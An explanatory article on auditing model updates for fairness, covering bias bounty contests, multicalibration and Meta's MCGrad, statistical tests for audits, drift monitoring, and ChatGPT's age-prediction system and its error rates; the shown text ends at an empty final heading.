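Software companies often pay outsiders who report security flaws. Twitter tried something similar for bias in 2021, with a week-long contest in which human judges assessed written reports about its image-cropping algorithm. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposed a contest in which a program both evaluates the submissions and updates the model.

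Anyone can submit a group on which the current model does badly, along with a better model for that group. The program checks both on test data that the participants haven't seen. If it accepts them, the system uses the new model for people in the group and the old one for everyone else. Overall error then falls by:

Share of people in the group × (old error rate in the group − new error rate in the group)

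Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and the new model reduces the group's error rate from 30% to 18%. Overall error falls by 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 percentage points.

The organiser sets a minimum improvement, ε. If ε is 1 percentage point, the program accepts this submission. Every accepted submission lowers overall error by at least ε, and error can't fall below zero, so the model can be updated at most 1/ε times, or 100 times in this case. If the model starts with an error rate of 28%, the limit is 28 updates. An organiser who pays in proportion to the improvement therefore knows the maximum total cost in advance.

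Requiring a better model is a sensible way to screen out reports of errors that no model could avoid. A face recognition system may do badly on blurred photographs because nobody could do well on them, and pointing this out would not help anyone fix it. But the requirement excludes most of the people affected by wrong inferences. Someone wrongly investigated by a welfare office knows about one error, and can't build a model or prove that the error is part of a pattern. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest software that would turn a participant's examples into a group and a model. Participants would need less technical skill, but they would still need a good number of examples.

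The minimum also disadvantages small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, its error rate has to fall by 50 percentage points to lower the overall error rate by one. An organiser can choose a smaller minimum, ε, but then needs far more test data.

### When one update undoes another

Groups overlap, so a later submission can harm a group that an earlier one helped. Suppose a welfare office has already accepted a better model for applicants born abroad. Someone then submits a model for applicants over 60 that makes fewer mistakes about that age group overall, but more about its members who were born abroad.

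| Mistakes | People | Before the new update | After it | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad, over 60 | 60 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Born abroad, 60 or under | 240 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Born locally, over 60 | 140 | 44 | 12 | 12 |
| Born locally, 60 or under | 560 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 169 | 149 | 137 |

The new model reduces mistakes about people over 60 from 50 to 30, so the program accepts it. But mistakes about people born abroad rise from 45 to 57. To repair this, the program submits its own correction, with people born abroad as the group and the previous version of the system as the better model. This correction prevents 12 mistakes, which lowers overall error by 1.2 percentage points, so it passes the same test as any other submission. It also reduces mistakes about older people, because the new model now applies only to people over 60 who were not born abroad.

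A repair can make the model less accurate for another group, so the program checks all the earlier groups again after each repair. Repairs count towards the limit on updates, so they can't go on forever either. *Diversified Ensembling* (2024), which describes a crowdsourced experiment with the same method, explains that the system records which version did best on each accepted group and returns to that version for the group's members when necessary.

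The protection is only approximate, because a group's error rate can still rise by up to ε divided by the group's share of the population. If ε is 1 percentage point, the error rate can rise by about 3 points for a group that makes up 30% of the population and by 50 points for a group that makes up 2%, so the smaller group has hardly any protection. A group that nobody has submitted has no protection.

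### Census data and a class of students

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the method on US census data from four states, on tasks such as predicting who had a job. They started with a deliberately crude model and submitted 11 demographic groups one at a time. Errors generally fell a great deal, and repairs were often necessary. In Oregon, the program accepted models for young and middle-aged people before the researchers had submitted a group of Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, so that group's error rate rose.

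They also ran the New York employment task twice, with the groups in a different order. The final overall error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error rates for Black people differed by 6.5 points. The researchers describe the two outcomes as quite similar, which is true of the overall rates. But the order of submissions can still matter a lot to one group, which should concern anyone running such a contest.

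In 2022, 83 students at the University of Pennsylvania competed in a trial contest in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams reduced its model's error rate from 27.96% to 16.68% in 15 updates. Its first two submissions were a new model for men and a new model for women, which together replaced the original for everyone and produced 97% of the gain. This suggests that the original model was weak and that most of the gain came from training a better one.

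The other 13 updates reduced error by a total of 0.3 points. The last one covered 0.09% of the people, and its reported percentages fit a group of 25 in which mistakes fell from 14 to 8. A gain that small could well be luck, especially since the students could see their error rates on the test data after every attempt. Teams that combined their own ideas with automated searches did better than those that relied on automation alone, which is some evidence that human participants help.

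### Reusing the test data

A contest that checks every submission on the same test data will eventually accept a worthless one. Suppose there are 1,000 people in the test data and the organiser requires an improvement of 2 percentage points. A worthless submission changes the predictions for 100 people and has a 50% chance of being right about each. If it is right about at least 60, it loses at most 40 correct predictions, so it has a net gain of at least 20 and passes. The chance of this is about 3%. After 100 independent submissions like this, the chance that at least one has passed is about 94%.

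Participants who see exact error rates can do more damage, because they can combine the changes that happened to help. The model then fits the particular people in the test data, and its measured error falls without any drop in its real error.

Using new test data each time would prevent this, but labels are expensive. Globus-Harris and colleagues instead have the program reveal only whether it accepted a submission. Their rule allows for sampling error, which raises the limit to 2/ε acceptances, so nearly all the answers in a long contest are rejections and participants learn little about the test data. For a contest with up to U submissions, the guarantee fails with a probability of at most δ if the number of people in the test data is at least:

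65 × ln(2U/δ) ÷ ε³

The number of people required depends heavily on ε but only slightly on the number of submissions, because the formula uses the logarithm of the latter. With 1,000 submissions, δ at 5% and ε at 1 point, the formula requires about 690 million people, twice the population of the United States. With ε at 5 points, it requires 5.5 million. These are worst-case figures, and more refined methods reduce them, but an organiser with 50,000 labelled records still can't rely on the proof and has to use caution and a final test on new data instead.

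Multicalibration has the same difficulty, because each update changes which people fall into each score range and therefore which query the algorithm runs next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also limit the information the algorithm gets from the data by returning a number only when its current estimate is clearly wrong and by adding random noise. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) presents a practical type of algorithm whose data requirement grows at the best possible rate, 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error. Halving that error therefore takes about eight times as much data. The paper also shows that measuring how far an existing model is from multicalibration can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated one, so an outsider checking a vendor's claim may have a harder job than the vendor.

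### What the labels and features leave out

All these algorithms assume the labels are correct. The hospital cost model's predictions of later spending were already close to calibrated by race, so a multicalibration algorithm that also used spending as the label would have changed little. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say their method doesn't address unfair data.

Selective labels are a problem too, because a welfare office that investigates only flagged applicants can't calculate the average residual for a whole group. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) adapts the updates to weak labels, which give only partial or indirect information about the truth. Such methods must still assume how weak labels relate to true ones, and the office can't check that assumption without investigating some unflagged applicants.

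The system also needs data on whether a new person belongs to a group before it can apply that group's correction. If an application form has no question about children, no update can single out parents directly. Other features sometimes serve as proxies, as in the experiments where the algorithm helped women and Black people without data on gender or race. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) shows how to use proxies to calculate an upper limit on the errors in groups that nobody recorded, and how to reduce that limit. A low limit can reassure an auditor, but a high one doesn't prove that the group's errors are large.

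Even when the system has the information, it may not be allowed to use it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that treating people differently because of a sensitive characteristic can be illegal. The winning students' separate models for men and women would be hard to defend if they were used to decide who gets a job or a loan.

Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their contest can't correct for people missing from the data or features that nobody collected, but they point out that it can reveal the need for better data. If many capable participants fail to reduce a group's high error rate, the cause is probably the data, not the training. The contest works only if people want to take part and the company acts on what they find. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes concerns that companies running their own contests have a conflict of interest and little incentive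 to use the results.

### Corrections at Meta

The largest known use of multicalibration is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that the company uses on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million corrected predictions a second.

MCGrad doesn't require engineers to list the groups to check. Tax and colleagues found that many of Meta's engineers struggled to say which groups mattered, so with MCGrad they only choose the features to consider, such as age and country. The algorithm trains a series of decision trees on those features and the original model's score to find the combinations where the predictions are off. It then repeats the process with the corrected scores, because a correction moves people into new score ranges where new errors can appear. After each round it measures the error on held-out data, and it stops when the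 error no longer falls. If the first round doesn't help, it keeps the original model.

On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced a measure of the worst miscalibration in any group by 56% on average. The original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which was given a list of groups to protect, reduced it by 1.4% in the same tests. On the listed groups alone, the original algorithm achieved a 36% reduction, and MCGrad achieved 54% without using the list.

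Meta also compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores with a single curve, on 27 models in live use. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them, and Meta adopted the MCGrad versions. In a separate comparison of 120 models, MCGrad improved 88.7% of them on log loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

These results are good evidence that the method works at scale and that companies have a commercial reason to use it. They are weaker evidence about fairness. Meta measured its own models across all users together, so the model might have improved mainly for people it already served well.

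Researchers also disagree about whether a separate correction is worth the data it uses. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which models with ordinary calibration were better multicalibrated than models whose developers had held back some data for a multicalibration step. Tax and colleagues say their results contradict this. Both may be right, since holding back data barely affects the quality of Meta's models but could make a small welfare office's model much worse.

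MCGrad's safeguard against harm is also incomplete. Meta collected results in two periods, and in the second, overall calibration error rose by at least 26% for about one model in ten. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse in either period and mostly blamed engineers' mistakes, such as training and test data that came from different populations. But drift creates the same mismatch without any mistake, and the researchers accept that the correction could make predictions worse after drift.

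## Testing whether an update helped

Developers usually accept an update because it scored better than the current model on data they had set aside. That score is weak evidence if they tried several candidates and kept the best one, as in a bias contest that reuses its test data. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested accepted updates on data that had played no part in the choice. Across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates performed the same as or worse than the old model. The share was 38% to 64% among updates with a measured gain of half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% among those with a gain above two points.

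Sunaryono judges each candidate on data that wasn't used to choose it, and accepts it only if the low end of its estimated gain is above a set minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less, but it also rejects small gains that may be real. These tests measure a model's overall score. Checking whether an update reduced errors for a particular group requires a different comparison and far more data.

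### How many people a test needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model catches 80% of the true cases in one group and only 75% in another, where a true case is someone the model should flag. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it exists (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of true cases required in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

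The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. If one person in ten is a true case, the auditor has to find out the truth about 10,900 people in each group. If one of the groups makes up 5% of applicants, a simple random sample would have to include 218,000 applicants. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples these sample sizes.

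Comparing an old model with a new one takes fewer people, because both models can score the same people. Suppose the new model catches 80% of true cases in one group and the old one catches 75%. If the new model alone catches 7% of the true cases and the old one alone catches 2%, about 280 true cases are enough to detect the difference. The models agree on the other 91%, so those cases don't affect the difference.

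Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses this to save labels. If two models reach the same conclusion about 97% of people, their error rates can't differ by more than 3 percentage points, whatever the true answers are. An organisation that would tolerate a 3-point increase in errors could therefore accept the update without checking anyone. If the models disagree more often, an auditor needs to check only people on whom they disagree. In replays of updates to 785 pairs of models, 56% of the harmless updates passed without any labels. When labels were necessary, the method typically used 327, compared with 2,906 for checking people at random. The auditor can also look at the results every day and stop as soon as they are clear, which would make an ordinary significance test unreliable.

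The saving is smaller for an auditor who wants to know whether a gap between groups has narrowed. The size of a gap depends on how many true cases each model catches in each group, so the auditor also needs to know the truth about people the models agree on.

### The updated model and its frozen predecessor

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) studies how reliably an audit can detect a change in a gap. In its design, an organisation keeps a frozen copy of its original model while it updates the working one. In each reporting period, both models score the same new people. The auditor knows these people's true outcomes, and the developers have not used their data for any update. Amsterdam's two tests used applications more than a year apart, so a change in the applicants could have looked like an effect of the reweighting. In a paired test like this one, any such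 change affects both models.

The quantity they estimate is:

Change in disparity = average over all periods of (size of the updated model's gap − size of the frozen model's gap)

If the true positive rates of two groups differ by 4 points under the updated model and by 7 under the frozen one, that period contributes −3. A negative average means updating reduced the disparity compared with leaving the model alone. The disparity could still be as large as it was a year ago, or larger.

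Measuring the size of a gap without its direction biases the comparison. Even if the frozen model treats two groups identically, one group will do slightly better by chance in any sample, so the model will seem to have a gap. With 500 true cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, this apparent gap averages about 2 points. If the updated model has a real gap of 5 points, the auditor subtracts too much and finds an average increase of 3.05 points instead of 5. Repeating the test over ten periods makes the estimate cluster more tightly around 3.05 but doesn't remove the bias.

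### When an auditor declares that a gap has narrowed

An auditor normally reports an estimate with a 95% interval. The share of such intervals that contain the true value is called the coverage, and it should be 95%. One common method, the bootstrap, draws thousands of new samples with replacement from the people in the audit and recalculates the estimate for each. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those estimates. The basic interval reflects these two percentiles around the original estimate.

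For example, suppose the estimated change is −2 points and the percentile interval runs from −3 to +1. The basic interval is also 4 points wide but runs from −5 to −1. An auditor who declares a reduction only when the whole interval is below −0.5 would call the result inconclusive using the percentile interval and a reduction using the basic interval.

Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of true positive rates to see how much this choice matters. They used 20 update histories, each a completed sequence of updates to one model, and audited each history 100 times. Every audit covered ten periods with 1,250 people in each. Since they had created the populations, they could check each verdict against the actual change.

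| Interval | Coverage | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | False claims of a reduction | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 0 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 13 | 1,581 |
| Basic, with smaller resamples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 20 | 1,428 |

With the percentile interval, 96% of these audits were inconclusive, even though each covered 12,500 people, more than most organisations would have the resources to check. An organisation that finds "no significant change" in an audit of this size has learned very little about whether the update helped.

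Switching to the basic interval produced nearly five times as many correct verdicts, but the share of verdicts that were wrong rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. In one audit, the basic interval indicated a reduction when the disparity had grown by 2.1 points. An auditor under pressure to report progress could easily try the basic interval after the first method came out inconclusive, and readers of the published result would have no way to tell. Auditors should therefore choose the measure, the method and the margin before seeing the data.

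The percentile interval is sometimes less reliable than the basic interval. In the example with a true increase of 5 points, it contained the true value in 12% of simulated audits, compared with 69% for the basic interval. Ceross and Zhu don't recommend either method for every case, and their simulations cover only one simple type of model, so an auditor would have to test the chosen method on simulated data resembling the real audit.

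A gap between groups can narrow because the better-off group does worse, so even a correct finding that it has narrowed can be bad news. Ceross and Zhu tested models that used US census data to predict whether people had a job. Averaged over 29 states, updating reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represented, the gap increased by 0.53 points, even though the models and predictions were the same. An auditor should therefore report each group's error rates before and after the update, and say which population the figures describe.

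### An update that helped most patients

An overall improvement can hide some of an update's effects, as a test on real hospital records shows. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of updating models that predict which emergency patients will be admitted to hospital. One retrains the model on the same kinds of data as before, and the other adds laboratory results. Some patients still had no laboratory results three hours after arrival.

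The team used each model to list the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk. The update with laboratory results caught more of the admitted patients overall. But among admitted patients who had no results, it caught only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. The list had a fixed length, so patients without results lost their places to patients whose new data had raised their scores.

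The researchers found the loss in every group they checked by race, age, sex and type of insurance. An audit that broke down the results only by those characteristics might have found improvement everywhere, because the people harmed were a minority within each group. To fix this, the researchers kept the new scores but set a separate threshold for patients without results, so that these patients received the same share of alerts as before. This restored most or all of the lost detections with almost no harm to the other patients. These results are a good reason to check any group that an update treats differently by design, such as people who lack the new data, whether or not the law protects that group.

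### When the owner keeps changing the model

A thorough audit can take months, and the owner may replace the model before it ends. One earlier approach required the owner to keep the same predictions for everyone in the audit sample, which in practice ruled out any meaningful update. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask what an auditor can certify if the owner is free to change the model.

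They concentrate on statistical parity, the difference between two groups in the share of people flagged. The auditor receives a sample of the current model's decisions and is told which models the owner might adopt next, for instance any random forest of a certain size. An update is property-preserving if it changes the audited property, here the parity gap, by no more than a tolerance ε. If the current model flags 12% of women and 10% of men, an update that flags 22% and 20% preserves the property because the gap is still two percentage points.

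Ajarra and Basu distinguish two tasks. A weak audit estimates the gap and finds one permitted model that preserves it. A strong audit finds all such models, so that the owner can switch between them without a new audit. Their main result is that the number of people needed for a weak audit grows with 1/ε² and with the SP dimension, a measure of how many different ways the permitted models could treat the two groups. Patterns that amount to the same treatment of the groups count only once, so the SP dimension is never larger than the standard measure of how hard the models are to learn. If the SP dimension is infinite, no sample is large enough.

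If the owner has a finite list of permitted models, the sample needed for a weak audit is of the order of:

18 × ln(8 × number of models ÷ δ) ÷ ε²

Here δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 1,000 permitted models, a tolerance of 5 points and a δ of 5%, this comes to about 86,000 people. Allowing a million models raises it only to about 136,000.

These are worst-case figures, but they suggest that approving updates in advance takes a lot of data. To measure the parity gap of one known model to within 5 points, an auditor needs at most about 770 people per group. Measuring parity also requires no ground truth, since parity depends only on whom the model flags. An auditor with continuing access would therefore do better to measure the gap again after every update. Approval in advance makes more sense if access is rare or slow, and it works only if the owner describes the future models honestly.

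In modest experiments on the COMPAS data and a set of student records, Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple model with a neural network or a random forest. They say the error in the parity estimate stayed within half a percentage point, but the errors are 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the student records in their summary of the results with 1,000 samples.

A property-preserving update can also do a lot of harm. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 60 of the 100 are true cases. After an update, the model still flags 100 people in each group, but only 20 of those flagged in one group are true cases. The parity gap is zero before and after the update, but wrong flags in that group have doubled from 40 to 80. Ajarra and Basu outline how to extend the method to overall error, but the limits on sample size described here apply only to parity.

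### When equally good models disagree about a person

An update can leave every error rate unchanged and still reverse the model's conclusions about many people. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points may be equally accurate but wrong about different people. If they disagree about someone, the outcome for that person depends on which model the organisation happened to keep.

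Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a way to identify such cases and send them to a human reviewer. They train several models of similar accuracy, average their predicted probabilities, and calculate:

Consistency = distance of the average probability from 50% − average change in the predictions when the input changes slightly

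Suppose three models give a person probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%. The average is 60%, which is 10 points from the 50% dividing line. If small random changes to the input move the predictions by 4 points on average, the consistency score is 10 minus 4, or 6 points. That is below a threshold of 25 points, so the case goes to a human reviewer. If the probabilities had been 95%, 92% and 89%, and the predictions had moved by 2 points, the score would have been 40 and the system would have decided the case automatically.

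In the main experiment, the team trained 100 language models to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each model's error rate was within 3 percentage points of the best model's. The table shows totals of the outcomes they report for different numbers of models.

| Models | Cases sent to a person | Wrong predictions that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 30% | 3.6% |
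| 10 | 31% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 38% | 1.7% |

Using three models instead of one nearly halves the undetected errors, and using more brings smaller gains. The share of cases that need review rises from 21% to 38%, an increase that Banerjee and colleagues call moderate but that would be a serious burden for a welfare office. They found similar patterns with film reviews and with two datasets about people, one on income and one on bank customers.

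In the remaining errors, the models agree on a wrong answer. These errors may be the most worrying in an audit of inferences about people, because models that learn from the same biased records tend to repeat the same bias. The experiment also assumed that the human reviewer was always right.

### What to watch between audits

Labelled audits are expensive, so most organisations can run them only occasionally. In between, they can watch for drift in the applicants, the scores or the share of each group flagged. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of people in each category at two times. If p is a category's earlier share and q its current share:

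PSI = sum over all categories of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

Suppose a welfare office sorts its applicants into three bands by risk score.

| Score | Last year | This year | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means substantial change. The office would therefore conclude that little had changed, even though the share of high scores had risen by half.

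Ba (2026) explains in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that the rule has no statistical basis. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the objection that it ignores the number of people and categories. A proper test multiplies the PSI by nm ÷ (n + m), where n and m are the numbers of people in the two samples, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. For three categories, the 5% cut-off is 5.99. With 1,000 applicants in each year, the office's result is 500 × 0.063, or about 31, far more than chance would produce. With 100 in each year, it is about 3, which could easily be chance.

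The rule of thumb can also raise false alarms. With ten categories and 100 people in each sample, a PSI below about 0.34 is not evidence of drift under the test, but the rule calls 0.25 or more a substantial change. An office that uses the test on 50 features every month at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a month even without any drift, so Ba adds a correction for testing many features at once.

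No version of the PSI can detect a change in what the features mean. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants get a high score in both years, and the numbers in the other bands don't change either. Last year 120 of the 200 high-scoring applications contained a mistake. Then the city simplifies its form, and this year only 40 do. The PSI is zero, but the false discovery rate has risen from 40% to 80%. Checking a small random sample of applications every month would catch a change this large, but not one of a few percentage points.

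### When the auditor has to guess who belongs to which group

Comparisons between groups assume that the auditor knows who belongs to each group. US lenders, for example, often have no record of their customers' race. In such cases, auditors commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. The simplest way to use these probabilities is to assign a person to a group if their probability of belonging to it is high enough.

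*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that the estimated disparity can depend heavily on where the auditor sets that cut-off. The paper proposes a weighted estimate, in which someone with a 70% probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) describes a deeper problem. Race, location and loan decisions are related, so people whose race is easy to guess may be treated differently from other members of their group.

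This can mislead a test of an update. In an invented example, a town has 1,000 people in group A and 4,500 in group B. Half of group A lives in a neighbourhood with no members of group B, and the other half lives among group B. The auditor knows only people's addresses.

Before the update, the model flags 30% of people in the group A neighbourhood and 10% of everyone else. Half of group A and none of group B live in that neighbourhood, so the model flags 20% of group A and 10% of group B. The update lowers the rate in the neighbourhood to 20% and raises it to 20% for members of group A who live elsewhere, while group B stays at 10%. The true gap between the groups is still 10 points.

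| Gap between the groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10 points | 10 points |
| Each person assigned to the likelier group | 20 points | 9 points |
| Weighted by probability | 10 points | 4.5 points |

Both methods' estimates of the gap have more than halved, although the gap itself hasn't changed. The weighted estimate was right before the update because everyone outside the neighbourhood was equally likely to be flagged, whatever their group. This was no longer true after the update, but the auditor couldn't have known that from the data they had. A larger sample would only make the wrong estimates more precise. To detect the change, the auditor would have to ask some people outside the neighbourhood which group they belong to and compare their answers with the flags.

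## ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI asks ChatGPT users for their age but also estimates it, because some children give a false date of birth. Since January 2026, the company has used a model to predict whether an account belongs to someone under 18. If it probably does, OpenAI moves the account into a restricted version of the chatbot. OpenAI learns a user's age for certain only if the user chooses to prove it.

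### Signals and consequences

OpenAI announced the plan in September 2025. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict, and that it would treat users as under 18 whenever it was unsure of their age.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a user talks about. None of these signals comes close to proving a user's age. Many adults ask about algebra homework because they have children, and a nurse who works nights may be active at odder hours than a teenager.

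OpenAI now moves an account to ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched in August 2026, if it predicts that the user is under 18. Users who give their age as 13 to 17 also go there automatically, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The teen version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It shows no ads.

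Predictions can change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may receive an email saying that their account has moved to the teen version, even if they gave an adult date of birth at signup. Repeated prediction gives the system more chances both to identify minors and to misclassify adults. If each monthly prediction had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging an adult, about 6% of adults would be flagged at least once in a year. One person's predictions are probably related, which would make the real increase smaller, but a single-day error rate would still understate how many adults are affected.

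### What is known about the errors

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18. If that rate applied to all of them, the system would have classed about 12 million minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises the Journal's report.

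The 12% is a false negative rate, but it isn't clear which minors it covers. The system can't miss a minor who states their true age. Suppose the rate covers all minors, and 70 of every 100 state their true age. The 12 that the system misses then all come from the other 30, so it misses 40% of the people it was built to find. If OpenAI tested only minors who had given a false age, the rate for that group is 12%, and the system missed fewer than 12 million minors.

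The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a different error rate, about 10% in internal testing, and concludes that one in ten users could be misclassified. That would be around 100 million people, most of them adults, if the rate applies to all users, or 10 million if it applies only to minors.

The system has mistakenly placed adults in the teen version of ChatGPT. PiunikaWeb (2025) described complaints in November 2025, before the full rollout, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* found that this was still happening to paying subscribers as the system rolled out globally. Such complaints can't show how common the problem is. OpenAI concedes that age prediction is "not perfect", but its announcements and help page don't say how often the system mistakes adults for minors or minors for adults.

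### Small rates and a billion users

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Subtracting the earlier figure of 100 million minors leaves roughly 900 million adults. A hypothetical false positive rate of only 2% would put 18 million of those adults in the teen version.

The table shows how the errors might change with the threshold, which here is a predicted probability that the user is under 18. The 12% comes from the reporting, but the other rates and all three thresholds are hypothetical.

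| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% (5 million) | 6% (54 million) | 36% |
| 30% | 12% (12 million) | 2% (18 million) | 17% |
| 70% | 25% (25 million) | 0.5% (4.5 million) | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from 30% to 10% would protect 7 million more minors and restrict 36 million more adults, or about five adults for each minor. That may be reasonable when the adults lose some role play and can regain it by showing a passport. OpenAI's policy of choosing the teen version when in doubt implies a fairly low threshold, but the company hasn't disclosed it.

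### A test with invented teenagers

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested the system from outside in September 2026. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, both during and after school hours. The prompts were about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing rides from their parents.

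No account moved to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13, although ChatGPT's replies sometimes referred to that age correctly. ChatGPT also never asked the testers to verify their age when they signed up.

This result would be unlikely with a 12% miss rate. If the system missed each such account 12% of the time, independently, it would miss all three only about once in 580 tries. It may miss far more of the minors who lie about their age. It may also need more than a week of activity, which would leave a child with a new account unprotected for at least that long. Or the adult testers' habits may have revealed their age, since the model uses more than conversation topics. OpenAI disputed the institute's wider assessment and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable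 Risk* (2026).

The test used several accounts, all based in the San Francisco area, which is too few to produce an error rate. But it exposed a specific fault that OpenAI could fix. A user can state their age in a chat, and the chatbot can repeat it, without any effect on the account. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that an earlier test by the Family Online Safety Institute, in November 2025, also found weaknesses in age checks. That test predates the current product.

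### The postponed adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then in the first quarter of 2026. It postponed the launch again in early March, and late that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and OpenAI seems not to have set one by early December.

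The age errors were one of several reasons. OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the plan, some staff doubted that it suited the company's mission, and models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The Next Web suggests that investors may have been decisive, because they saw little profit in the feature and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation. The error rate increased that risk. When OpenAI postponed the launch in early March, it said it wanted to put other products first and also mentioned internal concerns and technical challenges, according to The Decoder. It told the Wall Street Journal that "getting the experience right will take more time" (quoted in Tangermann, *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*). Later that month it told the Financial Times that it would first do long-term research on how explicit chats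 and emotional attachments affect people.

Shelving adult mode limited the harm from missed minors, though it didn't make the model more accurate. A 14-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult loses the teen safeguards and may see ads, but still can't get erotica, as they could have with adult mode. A threshold that is good enough for deciding who gets teen safeguards may therefore be much too high for deciding who can get erotica. OpenAI could have avoided relying on predictions by checking the age of everyone who wanted adult mode, but that would have meant asking for a selfie or passport from people who might especially dislike being identified.

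### Correction by selfie or passport

An adult in the teen version can verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes them within seven days and passes OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that account's age.

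This corrects only the user's record, so the model will still flag the next night-shift nurse who asks about algebra. The exemption makes the correction fairly durable, because the next prediction could otherwise undo it. But it also preserves mistakes. A selfie check apparently produces another estimate, based on the face, and if a 16-year-old passes as 20, later predictions will not correct the error.

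In January OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age, but the help page now says that the availability of age verification varies by account. Adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version, while others have to check whether their settings offer the option.

Some adults refuse on principle to verify their age. One user wrote on Reddit that they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie, according to TechRadar. PiunikaWeb quoted a subscriber who asked why paying by credit card didn't count as proof of age. Paying by card is useful evidence, but a parent can pay for a teenager's account.

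OpenAI also says that using age prediction helps it learn which signals improve accuracy, and that it continuously refines the model with what it learns. It hasn't disclosed whether the results of Persona's checks serve as training labels, how many flagged adults complete a check, how often it updates the model, or whether any new version made fewer mistakes than the last. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. Two months later, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that OpenAI still hadn't published data that would let outsiders check how well individual safety features work.

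### Why missed minors stay invisible

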